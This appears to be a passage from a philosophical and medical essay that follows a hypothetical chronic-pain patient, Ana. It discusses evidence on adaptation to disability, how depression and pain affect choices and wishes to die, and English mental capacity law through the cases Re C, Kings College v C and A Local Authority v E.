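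One would expect people to adapt least to conditions such as Ana's. People with rheumatoid arthritis, multiple sclerosis or an injured spinal cord have lower well-being partly because they are often in pain and sleep badly, according to the Blog of the APA's *How Disability Affects Well-Being* (2025). It is hard to attribute all of that to ableism, meaning discrimination against disabled people and a failure to accommodate them. *A Matter of Taste?*, about people with the paralysing disease ALS who use feeding tubes, suggests why pain might be different. When researchers ask these patients about their quality of life, they name the good things they still experience and treat their disabilities as facts of life. Constant pain and fatigue make it hard to have good experiences at all. Ana could get used to not running and still enjoy dinner with friends, but she couldn't enjoy the dinner if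 sitting hurt too much.

Someone can be cheerful while paralysed but not while severely depressed, because low mood is part of the illness. Adapting fully to depression would therefore mean recovering from it. Many people with chronic pain are also depressed, so we can't tell from a low average rating among pain patients how much of it comes from the pain.

Uncertainty about whether a condition will last may make it harder to adapt to. *Happily Hopeless* (Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues) followed 71 people for six months after bowel surgery. Those whose colostomy (or similar opening) was permanent became more satisfied with their lives, going from 4.06 to 4.52 on a seven-point scale. Those who could expect a reversal went from 4.44 to 3.95 and showed no sign of adapting. Only 33 people gave ratings at both the start and the end, so the result is tentative. But Ana's doctors can't tell her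 whether her pain will last, and a 40% chance that rehabilitation will work might be enough to stop her from adapting to the life she has.

### Why the two sides disagree

Part of the explanation is that healthy people forget how much feelings fade. Loewenstein and Ubel describe an exercise in which people recalled good and bad events in their lives and considered whether their emotions had weakened with time. Afterwards, the participants rated life with paraplegia or an amputated leg higher than before.

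Patients might also exaggerate their happiness to avoid seeming like complainers. To test this, Loewenstein and Ubel's team telephoned people with Parkinson's disease, telling half that the call came from their own clinic and the other half that it came from university researchers surveying the area. Both groups reported the same satisfaction with life, so the patients don't seem to have exaggerated their happiness for their doctors.

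Patients might also have changed what they mean by the numbers, which researchers call response shift or scale recalibration. After a year of severe pain, Ana might call a day "good" that she would once have called bearable. This does happen with some ratings, as older people have a less demanding idea of "perfect health" than younger people do. To test for it, the team asked people with diabetes or emphysema, and people with neither, to rate 26 other misfortunes, from dandruff to quadriplegia. If the patients had been using the scale more generously, they should have rated everything higher. They didn't, and they also ranked their own condition as less bad relative to the rest, which recalibration can't explain. However, *It must be awful for them* found that raters' own health did affect how they distinguished between milder and more severe conditions, which complicates this conclusion.

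That leaves the possibility that patients feel better because they want less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several forms of adaptation, including learning new skills, comparing oneself with different people, and changing one's goals. Ana changed her goals when she turned from running to writing. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, her new goals leave her better off. If it consists in having things that are good for people whatever they want, lowering one's goals is a gain only through the satisfaction it brings. So part of the dispute over whether patients "really" recover is about what welfare is, which surveys cannot settle.

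The trade-off results suggest that theories equating welfare with mood are too simple. People with colostomies reported moods similar to other people's, yet would give up 15% of their remaining lives to be rid of them. The exercise that raised healthy people's ratings of disability did not reduce what they would sacrifice to avoid it. Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that people care about things mood doesn't capture, such as meaning and the range of things they can do. Ana could be right both that she is happy and that she has lost something important.

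### Barnes and the charge of begging the question

Some philosophers would discount disabled people's satisfaction with their lives as an adaptive preference. Elizabeth Barnes objects that this argument assumes what it needs to prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her target as the view that a preference is adaptive when it settles for an inferior option. To apply that label to a disabled woman who is content with her body, we must already believe that her disability makes her life worse. The woman denies this, and her testimony is some of the best evidence available. Without independent evidence against her, we risk mistaking our own prejudice for an insight into her psychology.

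Hiller's review relies largely on disabled people's own reports, so although it looks like the independent evidence Barnes asks for, anyone who uses it has accepted that those reports have some value as evidence. The review can show that disability lowers well-being on average, but not that a particular woman who says she is content is mistaken. Barnes agrees that disability makes some people worse off.

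The philosopher Dan Brock accepts that disabled people may be as satisfied as anyone, but thinks serious disabilities can block access to activities that are valuable in themselves. Many disabled people describe what they do as well as how they feel, so we can look for such activities in their lives without having to trust their feelings. Connie Panzarino, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, was mostly paralysed and needed an assistant to reposition her every 20 minutes. She ran a therapy practice, exhibited art she made by mouth or computer, and took a blender to restaurants so that she could eat lobster with her friends.

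Still, some satisfaction does reflect deprivation. A man who has lived in an institution since childhood may be content never to choose when he eats or goes to bed. His contentment may be sincere, and he may be the best judge of how his days feel, but it would be a poor reason to deny him the choice. Begon answers Barnes this way, by distinguishing a person's interests from her entitlements. Likewise, if Ana's insurer learned that she was happier than expected, it should believe her and keep paying for her treatment.

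### Who gets believed

The philosopher Miranda Fricker coined the term "testimonial injustice" for cases where prejudice leads a listener to give someone's word less credit than it deserves. *Disability and Social Epistemology*, by Reynolds and Timpe, connects it with how regularly others fail to take seriously what disabled people say about their lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests testing for it by comparing disability with other experiences that change what people want and how they judge their lives, such as moving abroad, marrying and having a child. Few people distrust what new parents say about their lives because parenthood changed them, so anyone who distrusts a disabled person's report because disability changed her should be equally suspicious of new parents.

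The problem is serious in health care because the people who doubt patients' accounts of their own lives have power over them. Doctors are among those who rate quality of life with a disability as low. Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, note that these patients' quality of life is better than carers and relatives naturally assume. Carers and relatives are also the people most likely to speak for a patient who can't.

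Prejudice can also make people too ready to believe a disabled person who says they want to die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the worse people think a disability is, the less likely they are to see a request for assisted death as a sign of impaired decision-making. A doctor who thinks life in a wheelchair must be awful may doubt a patient who enjoys it but find a patient who wants to die reasonable. The same mistake harms both patients, even though the doctor appears to respect the second.

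### Contentment and despair

It would be unfair for a helper to believe Ana when she says her life is good but question her when she says that nothing will ever help, if the only reason is that the first claim is nicer to hear.

The dialysis study suggests a better reason. Patients were accurate about how they felt, but both they and healthy people misjudged lives they weren't living. "My life is good" is mainly a report about the present, while "nothing will help" is a forecast. Healthy people's forecasts about illness tend to be too bleak, and someone who fell ill a month ago has little more experience to go on than they do. If so, contented statements aren't always more trustworthy than unhappy ones. Ana's doctor should believe her when she says that today's pain is unbearable, because she is reporting how she feels. But her cheerful claim that she would gain nothing from rehabilitation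 is a forecast and could easily be wrong.

The harm a mistake would do matters too. If Ana's sister wrongly takes her to be content, Ana may miss help she could have used, but her sister can offer it again next month. If the assistant acts on despair that would have lifted, Ana loses her job. This reason also has exceptions, because some treatments work only if they start early, and refusing one out of contentment can be as final as resigning.

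Neither reason allows a helper to assume that despair is generally mistaken. The panel studies suggest that many people never fully recover their earlier satisfaction, and pain may be harder to adapt to than most conditions. If Ana had lived with pain for ten years and tried every treatment her doctors could suggest, her forecast would rest on more evidence than their optimism would. The fact that most other locked-in patients were happy doesn't show that the 7% who wished for euthanasia were wrong. A helper can reasonably tell a newly ill person that people in her position often come to feel better than they expect, though she may not be one of them.

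## How do pain and depression change choice, and do earlier wishes return with treatment?

When Ana says that nothing will help, she is making a prediction. Chronic pain and depression can both make it harder for her to predict well, and they can also stop her from acting on a correct prediction. These effects need to be distinguished because someone who is too tired for rehabilitation needs different help from someone who can't imagine getting better.

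### Pain takes up attention

Pain warns of danger by interrupting whatever a person is thinking about. Someone who steps on a nail stops thinking about her shopping list. Eccleston and Crombez named this the "interruptive function of pain", and *The impact of pain on memory* points out that in chronic pain the interruptions continue although there is no longer any danger to escape.

According to *Chronic pain and cognitive dysfunction*, people with chronic pain have more trouble than others sustaining attention, choosing what to attend to and dividing attention between tasks. The amount of trouble depends on how intense the pain is. *A comprehensive review of the supraspinal mechanisms of spinal cord stimulation* describes studies in which patients with high pain levels did worse only on difficult tasks, and patients with low-intensity pain did as well as healthy people on a test of mental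 control. Many patients also take opioids or other painkillers, so it's hard to tell how much of the effect comes from the pain itself.

Deciding about a rehabilitation programme is hard because Ana has to keep in mind the odds, the journey, the weeks of effort and what she might gain. On a bad day she may lose track of half of these. A helper can write them down for her and ask again when the pain is lower. If her answer stays the same, distraction probably wasn't the reason for it.

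### Reward and effort

Depression can make people expect less from activities. *Anticipation and Motivation as Predictors of Leisure and Social Enjoyment and Engagement* tracked young people in daily life and found that those with more symptoms of depression looked forward to activities less, felt less motivated to do them and enjoyed them less. The evidence on enjoyment is mixed, however. Valton, Mkrtchian and colleagues (2025), in *A computational approach to understanding effort-based decision-making in depression*, cite a series of studies suggesting that depressed people's pleasure in the moment is fairly well preserved. If so, Ana might enjoy a visit she had no wish for.

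Valton and colleagues studied willingness to work for a reward in 41 people with depression, 46 who had recovered from it, 36 healthy people with a depressed close relative and 57 healthy people without one. None of them were on medication. Each person considered 80 offers of 3, 6, 9 or 12 apples, shown on a tree. They could refuse an offer or win the apples by squeezing a grip for three seconds at 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of their maximum strength. The currently and formerly depressed participants, taken together, accepted fewer offers than the rest.

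The researchers fitted a model that separately estimated how strongly each person responded to extra apples, how strongly they responded to extra effort, and how inclined they were to accept offers in general. Depressed participants differed from the others mainly in this general inclination. They still preferred more apples and less squeezing, to about the same degree as everyone else.

A general reluctance makes Ana harder to persuade, but a better offer can still persuade her. In the earlier sum, joining the programme scored 2 and staying at home scored 0. The reluctance in effect subtracts a fixed amount from the score of anything that takes effort. If that amount is 3, joining scores −1 and she refuses. But if her doctors find a programme with a 50% chance of working, joining scores 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × (−10) − 3 = 2, and she accepts.

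Other experiments point to other causes. In *Impaired reward sensitivity in Parkinson's depression is unresponsive to dopamine treatment*, depressed people with Parkinson's disease also refused more offers, mainly because larger rewards attracted them less. In *Fatigue Symptoms Influence Effort-Based Decision-Making in Major Depressive Disorder*, Steward, Culbreth and colleagues (2026) offered 18 depressed and 26 healthy people more money for harder memory tasks. The two groups made similar choices, and people's fatigue predicted their choices better than their diagnosis or depression score did. But fatigue and depression scores were so strongly correlated that such a small study can't separate their effects with much confidence.

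Pain may have a similar effect without depression. Alldritt, Jammoul and colleagues (2025), in *Loss of effort in chronic low-back pain patients*, compared 82 people with chronic back pain, none of them more than moderately depressed, with 43 people free of pain. Participants chose between an easy button-pressing task for $1 and a hard one for up to $4.30, and were told their chance of being paid. The patients chose the hard task less often, especially when the odds were good. When the researchers adjusted for depression scores, the overall difference between the groups did not remain, but the gap still widened as the odds improved. Effort reduced the value of a reward somewhat more for patients in more pain. Brief pain makes healthy volunteers keener to seek rewards, so distraction is unlikely to fully explain the patients' choices.

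Formerly depressed participants in the apple experiment were as reluctant as currently depressed ones, so recovery might not restore Ana's old energy. But Valton and colleagues tested each person at only one point in time, so some participants may have been reluctant before they became depressed. That seems unlikely for Ana, who ran marathons.

### Pessimism and hopelessness

Depressed people also tend to expect worse futures, but they still seem to respond to evidence. In one kind of experiment, people estimate their chance of suffering some misfortune, receive new information and then revise the estimate. Healthy people revise more after good news than after bad. *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?* repeated an earlier finding that depressed people revise about equally after both. Researchers dispute how to interpret these experiments, but the healthy participants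 appear to be the biased ones. Someone who revises evenly can still make an inaccurate forecast if their first estimate was far too pessimistic. But the findings suggest that if Ana thinks rehabilitation helps one patient in ten, telling her the true figure may do some good.

Hopelessness is the belief that one's future holds nothing good, which is broader than doubting that one treatment will work. It matters a great deal to the wish to die. *Resilience in Cancer Patients* summarises a study of 406 people with metastatic cancer in which depression and hopelessness each independently predicted the desire for a hastened death. *Physician-assisted suicide*, a 2006 review, reports that hopelessness has a stronger effect than depression in some studies, and that most of the studies it covers found no significant role for pain. Pain could still matter to someone like Ana, because in the cancer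 study the disease affected the wish to die through depression and hopelessness. An international definition quoted in *SAHD-10* describes the wish to hasten death as a reaction to suffering from which the patient "can see no way out".

### When one option disappears

A person who "can see no way out" may have looked for one and found none, or she may be unable to look. Ratcliffe argues that severe depression can cause this inability and that observers easily mistake it for an unsuccessful search.

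Ratcliffe starts from everyday experience, in which a thirsty person sees a glass of water as something to drink. We notice what things offer or threaten without having to work it out, and the same is true of what we remember and imagine. Losing a career removes only particular possibilities, but in severe depression, Ratcliffe thinks, a person may lose a whole type of possibility, such as that of anything in her life changing for the better. She doesn't find it in her surroundings and can't imagine it. She may not even remember it, and so feel that she has never been happy.

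Suppose Ana is in this condition and says she wants to die. To choose dying over recovering and finding life worth living, she would have to weigh the two, and she can't weigh recovery if she can't contemplate it. Dying is then the only option she can consider, however good the reasons she gives for it. Ratcliffe concludes that she lacks the capacity to make this decision, even if she can still tell a good film from a bad one or see what a friend ought to do.

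He distinguishes this from a firm belief that recovery is unlikely. Ana could believe recovery is unlikely and still understand what it would be like. The memoirist Tim Lott, whom Ratcliffe quotes, described losing something more basic, "the almost born instinct that things are fluid".

A depressed person's certainty also differs from ordinary certainty because it extends to every future she considers, however much those futures differ. Someone who is sure that she should marry a particular person is no longer drawn to the alternatives, but she can still be undecided about where to live.

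Ratcliffe discusses Aurelia Brouwers, a 29-year-old Dutch woman with several psychiatric diagnoses who had an assisted death in 2018. A supporter said that she never doubted her decision, and Brouwers herself said, "I have never been happy." She may have considered the alternatives and found them all worse, and her life may really have contained no happiness. Or she may have been unable to remember or imagine being happy, in which case she would have said the same thing. Ratcliffe doesn't claim to know which was true, but he objects that doctors who approve such requests seldom acknowledge that there are two possibilities to tell apart.

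### How other people change what seems possible

Ratcliffe argues that the ability to decide depends partly on other people. Talking to a friend can make the week seem full of things worth doing, while an awkward or hostile conversation can make everything seem flat. We also expect other people to bring up things we haven't thought of, which helps us feel that our situation could change. A person who trusts nobody loses that source of possibilities. One of Ratcliffe's respondents wrote that when she was depressed and someone smiled at her, she wondered why they were laughing at her.

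This makes it hard to interpret a good relationship between a patient and the doctor who assesses her request to die. Ratcliffe compares her situation to that of an employee who has felt like a failure for months and expects only ridicule from his colleagues. By the time the head of the company calls him in to dismiss him, he doesn't consider staying, so he pleads for better terms of departure and feels grateful when he gets them. Similarly, a patient may feel relieved that a doctor takes her despair seriously, and the doctor's agreement may confirm her sense that nothing else is possible. But someone who can't imagine enjoying a person's company may still enjoy it when that person arrives, and the experience may bring back some of the possibilities she couldn't imagine.

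Some evidence suggests that good relationships can weaken a wish to die. In *Exploring the underlying structural mechanisms and whole-person perspectives*, 36 palliative-care professionals described cancer patients who had wanted to die sooner. They reported that some patients who had good relationships with relatives or staff found new meaning in their lives and chose to go on living. *The association between social connectedness and euthanasia and assisted suicide* includes a survey of 256 people with terminal cancer in Brisbane, in which those who wanted a hastened death had families that were less close and fewer people to support them. However, despair can also make people withdraw from their families or judge them harshly, which may explain some of this association. In contrast, Julião, Antunes and colleagues (2025) found in *Total suffering and will to live in persons with life-limiting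 diseases* that patients without family support reported a stronger will to live, on average, than those who had it.

### How could anyone tell the difference?

Ratcliffe says that a patient who can't contemplate recovery would insist it was impossible even if medicine could guarantee it. This suggests asking Ana whether she would join the programme if it were certain to work. If she is merely reluctant or pessimistic, she should say yes. But neither answer would be decisive. Ratcliffe allows that people can know in a "hollow" way that depression passes without this affecting them, so Ana might say yes as if the question were about someone else. If she says no, she may simply care less about mobility than she used to.

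Asking for details works better. Ratcliffe draws on interviews by Owen and colleagues with severely depressed patients. Asked about the future, such a patient may still say "I hope so", but she has difficulty saying what in particular she hopes for. An interviewer could ask Ana what she would do on the first Saturday after the pain eased, and what she would advise Ben, from her writing group, if he developed the same pain. If Ana would tell him to try the programme and can't say how her own case differs, that is some evidence that she isn't weighing her own recovery at all. A person whose prospects are poor may also have few specific hopes, but she can usually explain what has ruled the others out.

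Clinical impressions can be unreliable. The 2006 review quotes Dutch researchers who expected cancer patients requesting euthanasia to be less depressed than others, because their requests seemed well considered, but found that depressed patients were four times more likely to make a request. *Persons suffering from severe and persistent mental illness* describes how doctors assessing psychiatric patients try to distinguish between impulsive suicidality, chronic suicidality and a rational wish to die. But Berens and Kim (2022), in *Rapid-Response Treatments for Depression and Requests for Physician-Assisted Death*, observe that Dutch clinicians often give no detailed reason for concluding that depression did or didn't drive a request.

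### Does the argument prove too much?

Ratcliffe's argument doesn't disqualify every wish to die. In *Prevalence of depression and anxiety in patients requesting physicians' aid in dying*, 15 of 58 people who requested aid in dying met the researchers' criteria for depression, so about three quarters did not. Depression itself also needn't remove any possibilities. Sullivan and Youngner (1994) hold that a diagnosis of major depression is neither necessary nor sufficient for impaired medical decisions. They add that depression can leave a patient's understanding of the medical facts intact while impairing her appreciation of what they mean for her, which the law also tests.

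Broome and de Cates go further than Ratcliffe and suggest that there may be no actual case in which a psychiatric condition is bad enough to justify euthanasia and the patient can still decide. On their view, such suffering is unbearable partly because it seems endless, and it seems endless because the patient can't contemplate its ending. Ratcliffe finds this plausible for many patients but sees no good grounds for assuming it is true of all of them.

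A harder objection is that some cases really are hopeless. If Ana's doctors agreed that she would never recover, it might not seem to matter how she reached the same conclusion. Ratcliffe replies that if the law requires the patient to decide, she has to be able to decide, and a conviction that no evidence could shift isn't a decision, even if it is true. Her doctors would be relying on their own judgement. That reply succeeds, but it leaves open what they should do. They could still help her die because they judge it best for her, although that would not be deferring to her.

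The argument also seems to cast doubt on choices that nobody wants to question. A mother may be unable to contemplate abandoning her child, and we take this as a sign of how much she cares. Ratcliffe's distinction between certainty about one matter and certainty about everything explains her case, since she can imagine many good futures. It works less well for a cheerful patient who agrees to a dangerous operation and can't seriously contemplate dying in it. She isn't weighing her options either, yet few surgeons would refuse to operate. Ratcliffe accepts that higher stakes can justify a more searching assessment, but the operation may be as dangerous as anything Ana is considering, so a surgeon who takes the argument seriously should question the cheerful patient too.

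### Wishes that change within a day

A wish to die can be brief. *Desire for death in the terminally ill* (1995) describes interviews with 200 terminally ill inpatients. Nearly half (44.5%) had occasionally wished that death would come soon, but only 17 had a serious and pervasive desire to die. Ten of those 17 (59%) were depressed, compared with 7.7% of the other patients. The researchers managed to interview six of the 17 again after two weeks, and the desire had weakened in four.

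Chochinov, Tataryn and colleagues (1999), in *Will to live in the terminally ill*, asked 168 cancer patients in palliative care to mark their will to live on a 100 mm line twice a day. The median change was below 10 mm, whether the ratings were 12 hours or 30 days apart. But each patient's largest change averaged 33 mm over 12 hours and 68 mm over 30 days. A patient's will to live could therefore be steady for most of a month and still be very different on one day. Depression, anxiety, shortness of breath and general well-being best predicted the ratings, and their relative importance shifted over time. Only 29% of the patients admitted took part, because many were too ill or declined.

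Julião and colleagues collected daily ratings from 107 patients for up to 30 days and drew a trend line for each patient. Their results resemble those of an earlier study by Tataryn and Chochinov, which PsychiatryOnline reported.

| Trend in will to live | Tataryn and Chochinov | Julião and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Steadily high | 58% | 54% |
| Steadily moderate | 11% | 17% |
| Steadily low | 3% | 4% |
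| Falling | 18% | 22% |
| Rising | 10% | 3% |

Most dying patients in both studies kept a strong will to live, and more lost it than gained it. However, a trend line smooths out bad days, so patients whose will to live changed "steadily" may still have had large swings. If Ana says one night that she wants to die, a helper should find out whether she still wants to the next morning. A wish that lasts for weeks can't be explained by one bad night, but depression could still explain it, since depression can also last for weeks.

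### What happens when the depression lifts

Several researchers have asked depressed older people which life-sustaining treatments they would want, treated the depression and asked again. Lee and Ganzini (1994), in *The effect of recovery from depression on preferences for life-sustaining therapy*, began with 50 depressed and 50 non-depressed medical inpatients, and saw 34 of the depressed patients and 40 of the non-depressed patients again within six months. Preferences didn't change significantly, whether or not the depression had lifted. The depressed patients' choices were less stable than those of the non-depressed patients, except about resuscitation.

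Ganzini, Lee and colleagues (1994), in *The effect of depression treatment on elderly patients' preferences*, studied 43 psychiatric inpatients, 24 of whom were in remission when they left hospital. After treatment for depression, most wanted no more medical treatment than before, but 11 (26%) did. These 11 had started out more severely depressed and more hopeless, and had been more likely to exaggerate the risks of medical treatment and underrate its benefits. The researchers advised such patients to put off writing advance directives, which are instructions for a time when they can no longer decide.

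Hooper, Vaughan and colleagues (1996), in *Major depression and refusal of life-sustaining medical treatment in the elderly*, found larger changes in Australia. Among 18 patients whose depression improved, the average number of treatments they would accept for an illness with a good chance of recovery rose from 4.0 to 6.1 out of seven. For an illness with an uncertain outcome, it rose only from 2.3 to 3.4, and that rise could have been due to chance. Hooper and colleagues asked again after about 88 days, while Ganzini and colleagues asked after about 25, and wishes may take longer to recover than mood. Hooper and colleagues also point out that Ganzini and colleagues counted a change only if a patient wanted at least three more of 14 treatments, so a lower threshold would have given a different result. With 22 patients and no untreated group, the study by Hooper and colleagues can't show that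 treatment caused the change.

Depression doesn't always make people want less treatment. MDedge reports on a study of more than 2,500 people over 65 with chronic conditions, in which the depressed patients wanted more.

The desire to die seems to follow depression more closely. In *Impact of treatment for depression on desire for hastened death*, Breitbart, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2010) interviewed 372 patients with advanced AIDS and gave antidepressants to those with major depression. The desire for a hastened death fell sharply in patients whose depression improved and hardly changed in those whose depression didn't. But improvement was not significantly linked to taking the medication, so something else may have eased both the depression and the wish to die.

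### Faster treatments

Ordinary antidepressants take weeks to work, and a dying patient may not have weeks. Berens and Kim discuss three terminally ill people who had asked for an assisted death and whose depression responded quickly to ketamine. A 60-year-old woman with ovarian cancer withdrew her request. She said afterwards that she had made it largely out of guilt and had felt she didn't deserve other people's care. A 67-year-old woman with pancreatic cancer became more certain of her request and no longer felt guilty about leaving her family. An 80-year-old man with prostate cancer remained sure of his request throughout, but after treatment he began to have visitors and told his sister about his decision. Before treatment, he had believed she wouldn't care.

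Before treatment, assessors were unsure how much depression was influencing these patients, and two assessors disagreed about the man's capacity. Treatment gave them a way to find out that didn't depend on interpreting his words. This won't always be possible, because the treatments are expensive, some patients don't respond, and others refuse. The benefit may also be brief. In one trial of esketamine, a related drug, suicidal thoughts had fallen after four hours, but the effect was gone by 24 hours.

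A more recent trial, *Efficacy and Safety of a Single Dose of Psilocybin* (2026), gave 20 adults with depression and long-standing suicidal thoughts one dose with psychological support and followed them for 12 weeks. By the third week, scores for suicidal thinking had fallen by at least half in 15 participants, and at 12 weeks 14 had few such thoughts or none. Two got worse, and one of them was still worse at the end. The trial had no comparison group, and 12 participants started or resumed other medication.

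The trial also recorded how strongly participants agreed that "things will never get better". Among those who responded to treatment, the average rating fell from 3.9 before the dose to 1.9 on day 1. Among the five who didn't, it fell only from 4.6 to 3.6. A conviction that feels permanent can evidently weaken quickly, as we would expect from Ratcliffe's account. But the most hopeless participants benefited least, so treatment may do least to clarify the wishes that are hardest to interpret.

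### If the earlier wish returns

If Ana stops wanting to die when her depression lifts, that doesn't show her wish was a mistake. A hotel guest who wants to leave because of construction noise, and changes her mind when it stops, wasn't wrong about the noise. Similarly, if depression was much of what made Ana's life unbearable, she wanted to escape something that has now gone. If she made a mistake, it was being sure that the depression would never lift.

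The same difficulty affects the studies of older patients. Hooper and colleagues described the same imaginary illnesses before and after treatment for depression, but the patients' lives may have changed as well as their judgement. A depressed woman who imagines surviving a serious illness imagines returning to her depressed life. Once her depression has been treated, she has a better life to return to, so it makes sense for her to accept more medical treatment to keep it.

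Learning how she reached the earlier wish gives better evidence. The woman with ovarian cancer could say why she had made her request, and she came to see the guilt behind it as distorted. Such accounts have limits, since people who have recovered can misremember what their illness was like, as the former colostomy patients apparently did.

A person whose wish stays the same after treatment may still have been unable to weigh her options before it. The man with prostate cancer may have first made his decision because he could imagine nothing else, and kept it later because he had considered the alternatives. His doctors had better grounds for deferring to him after treatment, although he asked for the same thing both times.

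Ana isn't dying, so her doctors have time to treat her depression and ask again about rehabilitation and her wish to die. But she is in pain while they wait, and she may also refuse the antidepressants. Berens and Kim recommend assessing a refusal of antidepressants as a separate decision, since depression can affect it too.

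## How does the law decide whether an ill person's choice stands?

If Ana refuses antidepressants, her doctors may be sure she is making a mistake, but that doesn't entitle them to treat her. In England and Wales, an adult can refuse medical treatment for good reasons, bad reasons or none, provided she has decision-making capacity. (Detained psychiatric patients are an exception. The Mental Health Act 1983 allows doctors to treat their mental disorder without consent, even if they have the capacity to refuse.)

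Courts and legislatures in common-law countries have settled on a functional test for capacity, which looks at how a person reaches a decision. They could have defined capacity by diagnosis, so that nobody with severe depression had it, or by results, so that anyone who made a terrible decision lacked it. They chose the functional test partly because the older rules had rested on unfair assumptions about people with mental illness.

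### What a person has to be able to do

Researchers most often measure capacity with the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T), an interview that takes about 20 minutes. According to *Mental Capacity, Decision-Making and Emotion Dysregulation in Severe Enduring Anorexia Nervosa*, today's idea of capacity comes from American court rulings of the 1980s, which clinicians turned into things they could assess. The interview covers four abilities. If Ana were deciding about rehabilitation, she would need:

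- **Understanding:** she can explain in her own words what the programme involves and that about 40% of patients improve.
- **Appreciation:** she accepts that this information applies to her. She might know the figure perfectly well and still be certain, for no reason she can give, that she couldn't be among the 40%.
- **Reasoning:** she can compare joining with staying at home and say how each would affect her life.
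- **Expressing a choice:** she can say what she has decided and stick to it long enough for someone to act on it.

Appreciation is the hardest of these to judge. If Ana thinks her chances are worse than the average of 40% because two similar programmes did not help her, she appreciates her situation better than someone who accepts the average.

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which covers England and Wales, contains a slightly different list. To make a decision, a person must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate her choice. Appreciation isn't on the list, so courts usually deal with it under "use or weigh". For a person to lack capacity, her inability must also result from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. If Ana couldn't weigh her options only because her sister was bullying her, she would need protection from her sister,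 but she wouldn't lack capacity under the Act.

Several rules in the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* protect people from hasty findings of incapacity. Everyone must assume that Ana has capacity until somebody establishes that she doesn't. Before treating her as unable to decide, her doctors must take all practicable steps to help her, which might mean seeing her in the afternoon, when her back hurts less. They also can't conclude that she lacks capacity merely because her decision is unwise.

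If she lacks capacity, someone else decides in her best interests. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires that person to consider her past and present wishes and feelings, and the beliefs and values that would probably influence her if she could decide.

### A foot, a kidney machine and a feeding tube

The English test grew out of *Re C*, a 1993 High Court case. C was a long-term patient at Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital. He had schizophrenia and believed that he had had an international career in medicine and never lost a patient. When he developed gangrene in his foot, a surgeon gave him a 15% chance of surviving without amputation. C said he would rather die with two feet than live with one. As Wheeler (2023) recounts in *Capacity*, the surgeon removed only the dead tissue and the immediate danger passed, but the hospital wouldn't promise not to amputate later.

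The judge, Mr Justice Thorpe, divided decision-making into three stages: taking in and retaining the information, believing it, and weighing it. C passed all three. He didn't blame persecutors for the state of his foot, and he had come to accept that keeping it might kill him. The court barred any hospital from amputating without his consent, and he probably lived for at least another ten years. The ruling would have been just as sound if he had died, but his survival shows why doctors shouldn't treat a poor prognosis as a certainty when they judge whether a patient believes it.

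Parliament later replaced "believing" the information with "using" it. So when a patient says, as Ana does, that treatment can't work, her doctors have to ask whether she can use a prognosis she seems to reject.

MacDonald (2015) faced this problem as the judge in *Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v. C and V*, which concerned another patient known as C, a woman of about fifty who had always prized youth, beauty, money and a life that "sparkles". Within a year she went through breast cancer and the end of a long relationship, and lost her business and her home. She took an overdose of paracetamol and survived, but her kidneys stopped working and she needed dialysis three times a week. One doctor put the chance that her kidneys would recover at 85% to 95%, but expected it to fall below 20% if recovery took more than three months. C refused further dialysis, without which she was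 likely to die within ten days.

Two psychiatrists thought she lacked capacity. One said she had closed her mind to any future in which she recovered, and the other said she couldn't consider alternative futures at all. Ratcliffe says much the same of severe depression, although these psychiatrists suspected she had a personality disorder.

MacDonald found that C did have capacity. Her doctors had been less consistently hopeful than the psychiatrists supposed. The day before she appeared to dismiss the prospect of a good recovery, a doctor had told her only that it was a "possibility". Another time, she refused dialysis, spent an hour talking it over with her father and a friend, and changed her mind, which suggests that she could weigh what others told her. She also told a third psychiatrist, "I know that I could get better", and added that she didn't want to. MacDonald distinguished between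 being unable to weigh a prognosis, which shows a lack of capacity, and weighing it but giving it no importance, which does not.

The distinction is good but hard for an observer to apply. A patient who knows only in Ratcliffe's "hollow" way that she could recover might say exactly what C said. C was also speaking about two hours after taking an opioid painkiller, to a psychiatrist whose report MacDonald found seriously inadequate. However, one of her daughters remembered her saying repeatedly that she didn't care whether her kidneys improved. MacDonald called the case finely balanced, and in such cases the presumption of capacity favours the patient. C died later that month.

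The third case went the other way. 39 Essex Chambers' *A Local Authority v E & Others* (2012) describes E, a 32-year-old former medical student with severe anorexia. She had eaten no solid food for over a year, and her body mass index was 11.3 (18.5 is the bottom of the healthy range). Her parents and care team agreed that she should be able to die in comfort. Mr Justice Peter Jackson found that she could understand and remember the facts and communicate her decision, but couldn't weigh the advantages of eating because her need not to gain weight "overpowers all other thoughts". Strong sedatives and physical weakness had reduced her abilities further.

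Jackson then had to decide what was in E's best interests. Treatment would take a year or more, with restraint or sedation if she resisted, and had about a 20% chance of success. E had told a consultant that refeeding felt like reliving her childhood abuse about four times an hour. Jackson still ruled that doctors should feed her. *Anorexia* (Butler-Cole, Wenban-Smith and Kohn, 2024) quotes him as saying that he would have respected her wishes if further treatment had been futile.

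It isn't obvious why E failed the test that the second C passed. C disregarded her chance of recovery, and E cared about her weight more than anything else. The best explanation, from *Problems of Control*, is that courts in anorexia cases have relied on the patient's loss of control. Many people with anorexia find it very hard to eat or accept treatment even when they want to. On this reading, C made a choice most people would reject, while fear would have determined E's choice whatever she thought of the alternatives.

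Refusing food is both the choice being assessed and the main sign of anorexia. Jackson acknowledged a "Catch-22", in which a patient with anorexia who refuses treatment thereby shows that she lacks the capacity to refuse it. To avoid this, an assessor needs some other evidence of lost control, for example that the patient decided to eat, sincerely tried, and couldn't.

Clinicians make most capacity decisions, and courts never review most of them. 39 Essex Chambers compare E with Kerrie Wooltorton, a 26-year-old with a personality disorder who drank antifreeze and refused dialysis. Her doctors decided, without going to court, that she had capacity, and she died.

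### How often patients lack capacity

In 2008 Owen and colleagues estimated that 60% of people newly admitted to a London psychiatric hospital lacked the capacity to decide about treatment. Depression seems to remove that capacity less often. One estimate, using the MacCAT-T, is that 31% of inpatients with severe depression lack it, and some studies of depressed patients have found no impairment. These figures describe people ill enough to be in a psychiatric ward, so we should expect lower rates among people like Ana who live at home.

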